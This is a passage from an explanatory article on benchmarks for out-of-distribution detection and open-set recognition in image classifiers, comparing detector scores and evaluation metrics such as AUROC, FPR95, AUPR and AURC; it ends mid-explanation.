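# Out-of-distribution detection benchmarks built on unseen classes: what AUROC gains on few-shot open-set tests show

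## What an out-of-distribution detector does

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags inputs to a trained machine-learning model that come from a different distribution than the training data. Most research on OOD detectors concerns image classifiers, which learn to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. An ordinary classifier cannot answer "none of these", so a detector is added to give that answer. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that, without a detector, labels a selfie as a dish. To test a detector, researchers often hold some classes back from the classifier's training and check whether the detector ranks images of those unseen classes below images of the known ones.

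### The fox and the blurred cat

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that is then shown a fox. A fox looks a lot like a dog, so the classifier will probably answer "dog", but neither of its two labels is correct. If the classifier is shown an out-of-focus photograph of a cat instead, the pixels look unlike anything in the training set, but "cat" is still the correct label.

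The fox is a case of semantic shift because it belongs to a class outside the known ones. The blurred cat is a case of covariate shift, in which a known class looks different because of focus, style, camera or weather, but its label still applies. With $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the label, covariate shift changes $P(X)$ but not $P(Y \mid X)$. Definitions of semantic shift are less settled. Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, whether or not $P(X)$ also changes. Yang and colleagues define it as a change in $P(Y)$, which also changes $P(X)$. In practice, a benchmark treats an image as semantically shifted if its true class is not on the list of known classes.

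Almost everyone agrees that a detector should reject the fox, but whether it should reject the cat depends on the job. In a photo album, the classifier should go on recognising the cat, and a detector that rejects it makes the classifier worse. Yang and colleagues describe the purpose of detection as catching inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". They note that a model in medical imaging may have to be very conservative and predict only on samples that match its training distribution exactly, so blur in a scan could be a good reason not to make a prediction.

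Benchmarks have differed on whether a detector should reject covariate-shifted images. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), a 2020 method named Generalized ODIN was the first to bring covariate shift into OOD detection, and its evaluation counted every covariate-shifted image as something to reject. Later benchmarks counted all such images as known-class inputs. Failure detection is a compromise that requires the detector to accept a blurred cat only if the classifier labels it correctly. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes covariate shifts as a continuum from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, with no agreed point at which rejection should begin.

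*ImageNet-OOD* tested existing detectors on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted pictures of known classes. The detectors tended to score these pictures lower than pictures of new classes. Such a detector would reject a blurred picture of a known class, such as a cat, before it rejected a picture of a new class, such as a fox.

### Two fields with different test data

Two research communities have worked on detecting inputs from unseen classes. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition, the task of classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs from unseen ones. The paper starts from a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with a flat boundary. If the classifier is trained to distinguish dogs from frogs and birds, it labels everything on the dogs' side of the boundary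 "dog", however far the input lies from any dog in the training set, so it can easily label a raccoon "dog" too.

Scheirer and colleagues wanted a penalty for claiming so much empty territory. They called it open space risk:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ equals 1 when the system answers "dog" and 0 otherwise, $O$ is the space far from known examples, and $S_o$ is a large ball containing both $O$ and all the training dogs. The ratio is the share of the "dog" region that no training data supports. Shrinking that region to nothing would remove the risk but also reject every dog, so the task is to find the function that minimises both the risk and the ordinary error on the training data together.

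OOD detection developed a few years later from a different experiment. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a classifier on one dataset and fed it images from others. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a random known-class input gets a higher familiarity score than a random novel one, so chance is 50%. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, scored 95% when the novel inputs were photographs of scenes and 97% when they were random noise. Their tests on text were closer to the open-set design. They trained on 15 of 20 newsgroup subjects, held back the other five, and got 75%. The lower score came from the test with held-back classes, though the models and data differ too much for a strict comparison.

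Research on open-set recognition and OOD detection then developed largely separately. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) distinguishes the two fields by their test data. Open-set researchers split the classes of one dataset, while OOD researchers keep a dataset whole and add images from other sources. A smaller difference, according to Yang and colleagues, is that open-set recognition discourages extra training data. This rules out outlier exposure, a popular OOD technique in which the network also trains on sample images from outside the known classes. They still regard both fields as solving the same problem, detecting semantic shift.

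Foreign datasets make an easier test because they usually differ from the training data in more than their classes. Wang and colleagues tested the same scores on both foreign datasets and open-set splits. The softmax score that Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced averaged an AUROC of 93.4% over six foreign datasets and 88.9% over four open-set splits. On the split of TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, its AUROC was only 79.8%. Part of the difference may come from the classifiers, since each open-set split needs its own. Methods that did well on one kind of test tended to do well on the other, so their ranking carried over better than their AUROC values.

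OOD researchers have since moved towards harder tests. They distinguish near tests, whose novel inputs closely resemble the known classes, from far tests, whose novel inputs hardly resemble them. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark suite covering both fields, uses only semantic shift in its near tests and adds an obvious change of style in its far tests. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the near images come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, excluding 1,207 TinyImageNet images that showed CIFAR-10 classes. The far images show handwritten digits, clothing, textures and places.

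To cover cases like the blurred cat, *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proposed testing on four groups of images: ordinary known-class images, covariate-shifted known-class images, near novel images and far novel images. A detector has to accept the first two groups. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) adopted this setting and found it a significant challenge for every approach available at the time. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) applied the same covariate shift to both known and novel images, as a change of weather would. On ImageNet, detectors that rely on information about the training distribution fell to an AUROC of around 0.5, no better than guessing.

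### From image to decision

Detectors work in much the same way in both fields. A network receives an image $x$ and computes a representation of it, a vector $\phi(x)$. In the networks that most of these experiments use, a final layer turns the representation into $K$ numbers called logits, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, one for each known class. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit. The detector uses the logits or the representation to compute a single familiarity score $S(x)$, which is higher for images more like the known classes. If $S(x)$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$, the system accepts the image and reports the classifier's answer. Otherwise it rejects the image.

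The detector may wrongly reject the cat, or it may accept the cat and the classifier may then label it a dog. Closed-set accuracy, the share of known-class inputs that the classifier assigns to the right class, measures only the classifier's mistakes.

The threshold $\lambda$ normally comes from known-class images alone. A common rule is to set it so that 95% of them pass, so the system will reject one known-class image in twenty. FPR95 is the share of novel images that pass at that threshold, and lower is better. Unlike FPR95, AUROC does not require choosing a threshold.

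### Scores from the classifier's output

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the score nearest to hand. A classifier normally converts its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, and the maximum softmax probability is the largest of them:

$$S_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

A classifier's confidence score can be badly wrong and still be useful for detection, because a detector only needs familiar images to score higher than unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Real digits tended to score even higher, and the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90%.

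The maximum logit skips the conversion to probabilities:

$$S_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x)$$

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the maximum logit for classifiers with hundreds of classes. When many known classes look alike, the softmax function spreads probability among them, so an ordinary image gets a low softmax score because its exact class is hard to pick. On CIFAR-10, with ten fairly distinct classes, switching to the maximum logit raised average AUROC only from 90.08% to 90.22%. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, the average rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. A large part of that rise came from artificial images of blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of scene types missing from the training set, it rose from 61% to 64%.

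The energy score uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define energy so that familiar images have low values, which means that the familiarity score is energy with its sign reversed:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is usually 1, and in that case the three scores fit together neatly:

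$$\log S_{\text{softmax}}(x) = S_{\text{logit}}(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

Both terms on the right tend to be high for familiar images, so the subtraction cancels much of the signal. Suppose the clear photograph of a cat produces logits of 10 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", while the fox produces −3 and 5. The gap is 8 in each case, so both get a softmax score of 0.9997, but the maximum logit is 10 for the cat and 5 for the fox. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which an image from CIFAR-10 and a photograph of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy-based scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

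Across six out-of-distribution datasets, the energy score cut average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, while AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. The energy score is usually close to the maximum logit. At $T = 1$, it exceeds the maximum logit by at most $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For two classes, that is about 0.7.

### Scores from the representation

The other common scores go back a step, to the representation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, argued that the output layer is a poor place to look for novelty, because an image far from the boundary between two classes can get high confidence while being far from both classes too. This is the raccoon again. Their remedy was to measure the distance to the known classes directly. For each class $c$ they computed the average representation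 $\mu_c$ of its training images, along with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that describes how images scatter around their class average. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

$$S_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x) = \max_c \; -\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives a deviation less weight in directions where known images vary more.

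This treats each class as a Gaussian cloud, all with the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the representations and found that they did not follow such a distribution. Their own score assumes no shape. It scales every representation to length 1, $z = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert_2$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image:

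$$S_{\text{neighbour}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

The CIFAR-10 experiments used $k = 50$. On the same network, average FPR95 over five foreign datasets was 29.2% for the neighbour distance and 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five datasets, sometimes by a wide margin, but it accepted 83.5% of the photographs of places as in-distribution.

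These scores remain the standard comparisons, and newer methods do not always beat them. *TriScore* (October 2026) introduced a more elaborate detector and tested it on four classic open-set splits. The detector averaged an AUROC of 83.5%, against 84.9% for nearest-neighbour distance and 83.4% for the 2016 softmax score. The paper concedes that open-set performance is not the strongest reason to adopt the method.

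## What AUROC measures and what it leaves out

AUROC is the share of pairs, each made of one known-class image and one novel image, in which the detector gives the known image the higher familiarity score. Suppose a detector gives four known images the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and four novel images the scores 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which makes 16 pairs. The known images at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 each outscore all four novel images, and the one at 0.4 outscores two, so 14 of the 16 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.875.

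A working system also needs a threshold. To keep all four known images, the threshold can be no higher than 0.4, and the system then accepts two of the four novel images, those scored 0.6 and 0.5. A threshold of 0.65 would reject every novel image but also one of the four known images. AUROC is 0.875 in both cases because it depends only on how the scores rank the images.

### The area under the curve

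AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of known images that the system accepts (vertical axis) against the share of novel images that it accepts (horizontal axis) as the acceptance threshold falls.

In the example, the falling threshold first passes three known images, so the curve climbs to 3/4. It then passes two novel images, and the curve moves right by 1/4 each time. At the known image with 0.4 the curve climbs to 1, and then it moves right twice more. The area underneath consists of four columns, one for each novel image:

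$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac34+\tfrac34+1+1\right)=0.875$$

Each column is as high as the share of known images that outscore that novel image, so adding up the columns is the same as counting pairs. With $n$ known images scoring $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and $m$ novel images scoring $t_1,\dots,t_m$:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\#\{i : s_i>t_j\}}{n}$$

AUROC counts a tied pair as half, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) explains. Ties can lower AUROC by several points. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high softmax scores to exactly 1, which erases their order. When they used a vision transformer's softmax score to separate its right answers on CIFAR-10 from its wrong ones, AUROC was 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit numbers, for the same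 network and images.

### Why benchmarks use it

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it allows a fair comparison between scores on different scales, such as probabilities, logits and negative distances. It also needs no threshold. *OpenAUC* (2022) argues that open-set benchmarks should use a threshold-free metric because the best threshold depends on the share of inputs that are novel, which is unknown during training. Nor does AUROC depend on the ratio of known to novel images in the test set. If a benchmark had ten times as many known images with the same spread of scores, its AUROC would stay the same.

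McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUROC suits comparisons of methods made without a particular use in mind. If a known image sits just below a novel one in the ranking, swapping them raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are, and researchers making such comparisons have no reason to value one correction above another.

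Almost all papers on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection now report AUROC. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found none that left it out. *OpenOOD v1.5* uses it as the main metric for about 40 methods and also tunes them by choosing the settings with the best AUROC on validation images.

### From AUROC to FPR95

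If the scores follow a simple pattern, AUROC determines FPR95, the share of novel images that pass along with 95% of the known ones. Let novel images have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let known images have the same distribution shifted up by $d$. The difference between a random known score and a random novel score is then normal with mean $d$ and variance 2. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

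$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

The lowest 5% of known scores lie below $d-1.645$, so that is the threshold. The share of novel scores above it is

$$\text{FPR95}=\Phi(1.645-d)=\Phi\!\left(1.645-\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\right)$$

For an AUROC of 90%, $d$ is 1.81 and FPR95 is $\Phi(-0.17)$, or about 43%.

| AUROC | FPR95 under the normal pattern |
|---|---|
| 80% | 68% |
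| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 25% |
| 99% | 5% |

A detector with 90% AUROC would therefore accept more than four in ten novel images. Reducing both error rates to one in twenty requires an AUROC of 99%.

FPR95 has two meanings, because papers differ on which class is "positive" in the false positive rate (FPR), so published figures may not be comparable with these. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats known inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of novel inputs accepted, as here. *What Information Matters?* (2026) defines it as the share of known inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the novel ones. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, calls novel inputs positive but still fixes the threshold on 95% of the known data.

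FPR95 can depend heavily on which class counts as positive, as the eight scores above show. With so few images, a 95% true positive rate requires identifying every positive image correctly. If known images are positive, a threshold that keeps all of them also lets in half of the novel ones, so FPR95 is 50%. If novel images are positive, a threshold that catches all of them also rejects one known image in four, so FPR95 is 25%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warn that papers have published both versions under the same name. AUROC avoids this problem because swapping the classes and reversing the scores doesn't change which pairs are ranked correctly.

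Under the normal pattern, the two versions of FPR95 are equal by symmetry, so the formula can be used to check published figures without knowing which version they use. Real scores follow the pattern only loosely. *AOE* (2026) reports results for the softmax and energy scores on the same CIFAR-10 classifiers. On the near test, the softmax score had an AUROC of 88.0% and the energy score 87.6%. The formula gives an FPR95 of about 50% for both, but the reported values were 48.2% and 61.3%. On the far test, the energy score had a higher AUROC than the softmax score (91.2% against 90.7%) but a worse FPR95 (41.7% against 31.7%). FPR95 had been the energy score's strong point in the tests Liu and colleagues ran when they introduced it.

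The formula holds for some detectors. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) lists DICE on the same near test with an AUROC of 78.3% and an FPR95 of 70.0%, almost exactly the FPR95 the formula gives for that AUROC. It also lists GEN, another score computed from the classifier's output, with an AUROC of 88.2%, slightly higher than the softmax score's, but an FPR95 of 53.7%.

The discrepancies arise because FPR95 depends on one point in the tail of a distribution, while AUROC averages over all of it. This also makes FPR95 noisier. In the near test above, the standard deviation between training runs was 4 to 5 points for FPR95 and less than half a point for AUROC. A difference of a few points in FPR95 may therefore mean little, though the 13-point difference between softmax and energy is harder to dismiss.

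The same split appears outside image classification. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors that monitor agents trained by reinforcement learning. For simple anomalies, the same few detectors did best on AUROC, FPR95 and the delay before an alarm. For more complex ones, the best detectors differed by metric, so whoever deploys a detector has to decide which metric matters most.

### When novel inputs are rare

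Benchmarks usually contain a large share of novel images. In use, novel inputs may be one in a hundred or fewer, and then most alarms can be false even with a very good detector. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are novel. If a fraction $\pi$ of all inputs is novel, and the detector flags a share $a$ of the novel inputs and a share $b$ of the known ones,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi a}{\pi a+(1-\pi)b}$$

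A detector that flags 95% of novel inputs and 10% of known ones has an AUROC of about 98%, assuming normally distributed scores with equal variance. If half of the inputs are novel, its precision is about 90%. If only 1% are novel, then out of 10,000 inputs it flags 95 of the 100 novel ones and 990 of the 9,900 known ones. Its precision falls to 95 out of 1,085, or about 9%, while its AUROC stays the same. For half of its flags to be correct at this rate, the detector could flag no more than about 1% of the known inputs while still catching 95 novel ones.

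Recent papers on other detection tasks show how precision depends on the share of positives in the data. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculates that, in a stream where 1% of images are AI-generated, a single detector would have a precision of 57%, while an ensemble with more than nine times the false-positive rate would have 13%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 97% to 99% for spotting failed runs of AI agents, but 144 of its 165 test runs were failures. The paper notes that no real deployment fails that often, and that at realistic rates most flags would be false alarms.

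*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports false alarms in anomaly detection for surveillance video. With the threshold set to catch 90% of anomalous frames, and with training and test footage from the same dataset, the median was 26,406 false alarms per hour of video, which contains 36,000 frames at ten frames a second.

The usual remedy is to report AUPR, the area under a curve of precision against recall, where recall is the share of novel inputs flagged. A common way to compute it is to go through the inputs from least to most familiar, note the precision each time a novel input comes up, and average those precisions. For the eight scores above, the precisions are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5, so AUPR is 0.89. If each of the four known scores belonged to 99 images instead of one, so that 1% of the inputs were novel, AUPR would fall to 0.52 while AUROC stayed at 0.875. AUPR can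 also be computed with known inputs as the positive class, which gives 0.92 for the original eight scores. Readers therefore need to know the positive class and the mix of inputs to interpret an AUPR figure.

*What Information Matters?* gives the standard reason for preferring AUPR, which is that AUROC can look too optimistic when novel inputs are rare. McDermott and colleagues dispute this as general advice. They show that AUROC weighs all mistakes equally, while AUPR gives more weight to mistakes among the inputs that the detector flags first. Whether the extra weight is right depends on the use. It suits a team that can inspect only the 50 most suspicious images a day, but a hospital that must not miss a novel case should care more about the novel images that the detector ranks as least suspicious, however rare they are. McDermott and colleagues also prove that AUPR can favour improvements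 for groups in which positives are more common.

Their argument is about choosing between methods, and it does not change the count of 990 false alarms. Predicting the number of alarms requires a threshold and an estimate of $\pi$, and neither AUROC nor AUPR provides them.

### One threshold for every kind of novelty

A benchmark usually calculates AUROC separately for each novel dataset, which in effect lets the threshold vary by dataset, but a deployed system has one threshold for all inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested the effect of using a single threshold on two detectors built for CIFAR-10 classifiers. ODIN is a variant of the softmax score that uses a temperature and a small change to the input image. SNGP changes the network so that its representation preserves distances between inputs. For each detector, they set one threshold that flagged 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images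 and counted the novel images the detector missed.

| Novel images | ODIN: AUROC | ODIN: missed | SNGP: AUROC | SNGP: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 99.1% | 4.3% | 97.4% | 14.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.9% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 5.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.9% | 50.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% |

At the same threshold, ODIN missed one in 23 TinyImageNet images and about half of the SVHN house numbers. An average over the three datasets would hide this difference. The AUROC values for the individual datasets show it, but the drop from 99% to 90% looks modest for a miss rate twelve times as high. When the researchers used CIFAR-100 images to set ODIN's threshold, misses on SVHN fell to 17.0%, but ODIN then flagged 19.6% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

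Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object that AUROC does not measure the size of the gap between known and novel scores. Two detectors can both reach 100% even if one has a wide gap and the other has a gap so narrow that a slightly misplaced threshold causes many errors. They propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), for scores between 0 and 1. AUTC is the average of the areas under two curves, which plot the share of known images rejected and the share of novel images accepted at each threshold in that range. A perfect detector has an AUTC of 0, and random scores give 0.5.

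The definition simplifies. The area under the first curve is 1 minus the average known score, and the area under the second is the average novel score. Hence

$$\text{AUTC}=\tfrac12\left(1-(\bar s-\bar t\,)\right)$$

where $\bar s$ and $\bar t$ are the average familiarity scores of known and novel images. In the example these are 0.7 and 0.4, and AUTC is 0.35.

AUTC's main weakness is that it depends on how scores are scaled, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. Dividing all eight scores by ten doesn't change the detector, since a threshold of 0.04 now does what 0.4 did before, but it raises AUTC to 0.485, close to the value for random scores. They list two more limitations: AUTC gives both kinds of error equal weight, and it favours scores near 0 and 1 even where a well-calibrated probability would be more useful.

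In one case from the paper's own results, AUTC leads to an odd choice. On TinyImageNet, SNGP had a better AUTC than ODIN (0.26 against 0.34), although it missed more than three times as many images at the shared threshold. AUTC does measure something that AUROC leaves out, but it is hard to compare between detectors whose scores have different scales, as most do. It seems more useful to follow the paper's simpler recommendation of reporting the errors at one threshold, chosen without looking at the novel test data and used for every dataset.

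### Wrong answers on known classes

AUROC treats all known images as one group. If a classifier labels a cat "dog" with a familiarity score of 0.9, the AUROC is the same as if it had labeled the cat correctly with that score. In open-set recognition the label matters too, and researchers have proposed several metrics that count both wrong labels on known images and failures to separate known images from unknown ones.

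*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) introduced the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve. It resembles the ROC curve used to compute AUROC, but its vertical axis shows the share of known images that the system both accepts and labels correctly. At the lowest threshold, where the system accepts everything, this share equals closed-set accuracy.

Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and used characters from the Devanagari script as novel images. With the threshold set to accept 10% of the novel characters, the ordinary softmax network accepted and correctly labelled 90% of the digits. With it set to accept only 1%, that figure fell to 8%. A second network, also trained on handwritten letters as examples of what to reject, scored 98% and 97% at the same two acceptance rates. The gap between the networks therefore grew from 8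 percentage points to 89 under the stricter setting.

*OpenAUC* expresses the area under such a curve as a pair count. A pair counts only if the known image has the higher familiarity score and the classifier also labels it correctly. Suppose the classifier mislabels one of the four known images in the example. If it mislabels the image at 0.9, four pairs drop out and the result is 10 of 16, or 0.625. If it mislabels the image at 0.4, two pairs drop out and the result is 0.75. Multiplying AUROC by closed-set accuracy would give 0.656 in both cases, so it would not distinguish a confident mistake from one that a threshold can catch.

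The area still has some of AUROC's drawbacks. *GHOST* (2025) objects that the area combines all possible thresholds, "which is not how systems operate". It proposes setting the threshold so that the system correctly labels 95% as many known images as it would without rejection, then reporting the share of novel images accepted at that threshold. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) notes that some methods give so many images a score of 1 that no threshold brings the share of accepted novel images close to zero, so the left end of the curve is missing.

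### Detecting failures instead of novelty

Jaeger and colleagues question what OOD detection benchmarks measure. The stated purpose of OOD detection papers is often to catch a classifier's errors, but their tests measure whether a detector can tell which dataset an image came from. A detector therefore gets credit for accepting a known-class image even when the classifier mislabels it. A metric for catching errors should instead be based on whether the classifier's predictions are correct.

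They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), an older metric from research on classifiers that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and risk is the share of those it gets wrong. AURC is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Accepting a novel image always counts as an error, because no known label is right for it.

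Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, applies this to six sets of images, including tissue samples, camera-trap photos of wild animals, and the CIFAR datasets. It tests classifiers on ordinary test images, new varieties of known classes (such as an unfamiliar breed), artificially corrupted images, and images of unseen classes. Jaeger and colleagues took the scores from four research fields whose methods had rarely been compared, and calculated them for convolutional networks and a vision transformer. For the tests on unseen classes, they removed the images of known classes that the classifier got wrong, to focus on novelty.

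None of the newer methods beat the softmax score across the whole range, though in some cases the best version of the softmax score averaged several predictions made with parts of the network randomly switched off. A gain on one test can fail to carry over to others. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, the maximum logit improved AURC from 0.321 to 0.270 when the novel images came from TinyImageNet, but worsened it from 0.070 to 0.088 on ordinary test images and from 0.289 to 0.312 on corrupted ones.

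Jaeger and colleagues conclude that methods from OOD detection do best only on novel images from very different datasets, and mostly lose that advantage on unseen classes that resemble the known ones. Their results for the Mahalanobis distance are slightly better than that conclusion implies. Combined with the transformer, it beat the softmax score on held-back house-number digits (0.124 against 0.147, where lower is better) and on CIFAR-10 images shown to a CIFAR-100 classifier (0.219 against 0.238). It did much worse on held-back animals from the camera traps (0.360 against 0.267).

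AURC has its own flaw. Some of the same researchers later pointed out in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) that it gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. For example, if the most confident of four answers is the only wrong one, the risk is 1 after one answer, 1/2 after two, 1/3 after three and 1/4 after four, which averages 0.52. If the second most confident answer is the wrong one instead, the average is 0.27.

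Traub and colleagues propose an alternative, AUGRC, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, not just the accepted ones. They describe the result as the average rate of silent failures, meaning wrong answers that the system lets through.

| Position of the wrong answer | Average as in AURC | Average as in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
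| 3 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 4 (least confident) | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In AUGRC every step down the ranking is worth the same, as in AUROC. In fact it depends on only two numbers, the accuracy $A$ and the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, written here as $\text{AUROC}_f$:

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC}_f)\,A(1-A)+\tfrac12(1-A)^2$$

A classifier with 90% accuracy and an $\text{AUROC}_f$ of 90% gets 0.014, while one with 95% accuracy and an $\text{AUROC}_f$ of 80% gets 0.011, which is better. The second classifier's confidence score separates errors from correct predictions less well, but the classifier makes half as many errors.

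Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores on the six FD-Shifts datasets by both metrics, and the top three changed on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, one method was more accurate and ranked errors better than another, but AURC placed it lower because of a few very confident errors out of 446. Many of the images behind those few errors were ambiguous or mislabeled.

Unlike AUROC, both metrics depend on the mix of known and novel test images. Even a system that labels every known image correctly and ranks all of them above every novel one has an AURC of 0.15 if half of the test images are novel and 0.005 if a tenth are. AURC values from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, which is a good reason to keep reporting AUROC alongside them.

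*MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, shows that detectors can help reduce prediction error even when they are poor at recognizing unfamiliar inputs. Its detectors were on average hardly better than chance at telling unfamiliar materials from familiar ones. Yet for every detector in its risk-coverage comparison, declining to predict on the inputs it scored as most anomalous typically reduced error more than declining at random.

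## How benchmarks decide which classes count as unseen

An AUROC also depends on which novel images the detector has to reject. Splitting one dataset's classes into known and novel keeps other differences between the images small, but taking the novel images from a second dataset does not. Later benchmarks use unseen classes selected by their similarity to the known ones, and in the most careful benchmarks, people also check the images.

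### Splitting one dataset

Neal, Olson and colleagues, in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, set up the splits that became standard in open-set recognition after 2018. For MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10, they chose six classes at random from each dataset as known and left the other four unseen. For two further tests, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, they trained on the four vehicle classes in CIFAR-10 and drew 10 or 50 unseen animal classes from CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes. Using vehicles as the known classes and animals as the unseen ones keeps the same kind of object from appearing in both groups. In TinyImageNet, 20 classes are known and 180 unseen.

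Researchers average the results over five random splits, because the scores depend on which classes are unseen. CIFAR-10 contains both cats and dogs, for instance, and 53% of the possible splits make one known and the other unseen. For the softmax score on CIFAR-10, Neal and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 3.8 points between splits, compared with 0.6 on MNIST. Their own method raised the CIFAR-10 average from 67.7% to 69.9%. Using five different splits could shift the average by a similar amount by chance, since the standard error of a five-split average is about 1.7 points. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, avoided this problem by reusing the splits of an earlier paper.

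### Why counting classes is not enough

Researchers often describe the difficulty of a split by its "openness", a measure that Scheirer and colleagues introduced:

$$\text{openness}=1-\sqrt{\frac{2N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}}+N_{\text{target}}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{train}}$ is the number of classes in training, $N_{\text{test}}$ the number in the test, and $N_{\text{target}}$ the number the system has to recognise. In the standard splits, the training and target classes are the same $K$ known classes, and the test adds $U$ unseen ones, so the fraction under the root is $2K/(2K+U)$. Six known and four unseen classes give $1-\sqrt{12/16}$, or 13.4%. Neal and colleagues used a different formula, $1-\sqrt{K/(K+U)}$, which gives 22.5% for the same split.

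The table lists openness, calculated with the original formula, alongside softmax AUROC results from Neal and colleagues and maximum-logit AUROC results from Vaze and colleagues. Vaze and colleagues trained their networks for longer and with better methods after finding that AUROC tends to rise with closed-set accuracy.

| Split | Known / unseen | Openness | Softmax score | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
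| MNIST | 6 / 4 | 13.4% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| SVHN | 6 / 4 | 13.4% | 88.6% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 13.4% | 67.7% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 / 10 | 33.3% | 81.6% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 / 50 | 62.9% | 80.5% | 96.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 / 180 | 57.4% | 57.7% | 83.0% |

*Open-set Recognition via Augmentation-based Similarity Learning* (2022) measures difficulty by openness and therefore calls CIFAR+50 harder than CIFAR+10. CIFAR+50 is harder by only about one point of AUROC, although its openness is almost twice as high. CIFAR-10 has the same low openness as MNIST but is harder than both CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50.

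The reason lies in how AUROC handles a mixture. If each unseen class contributes the same number of images, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the separate classes:

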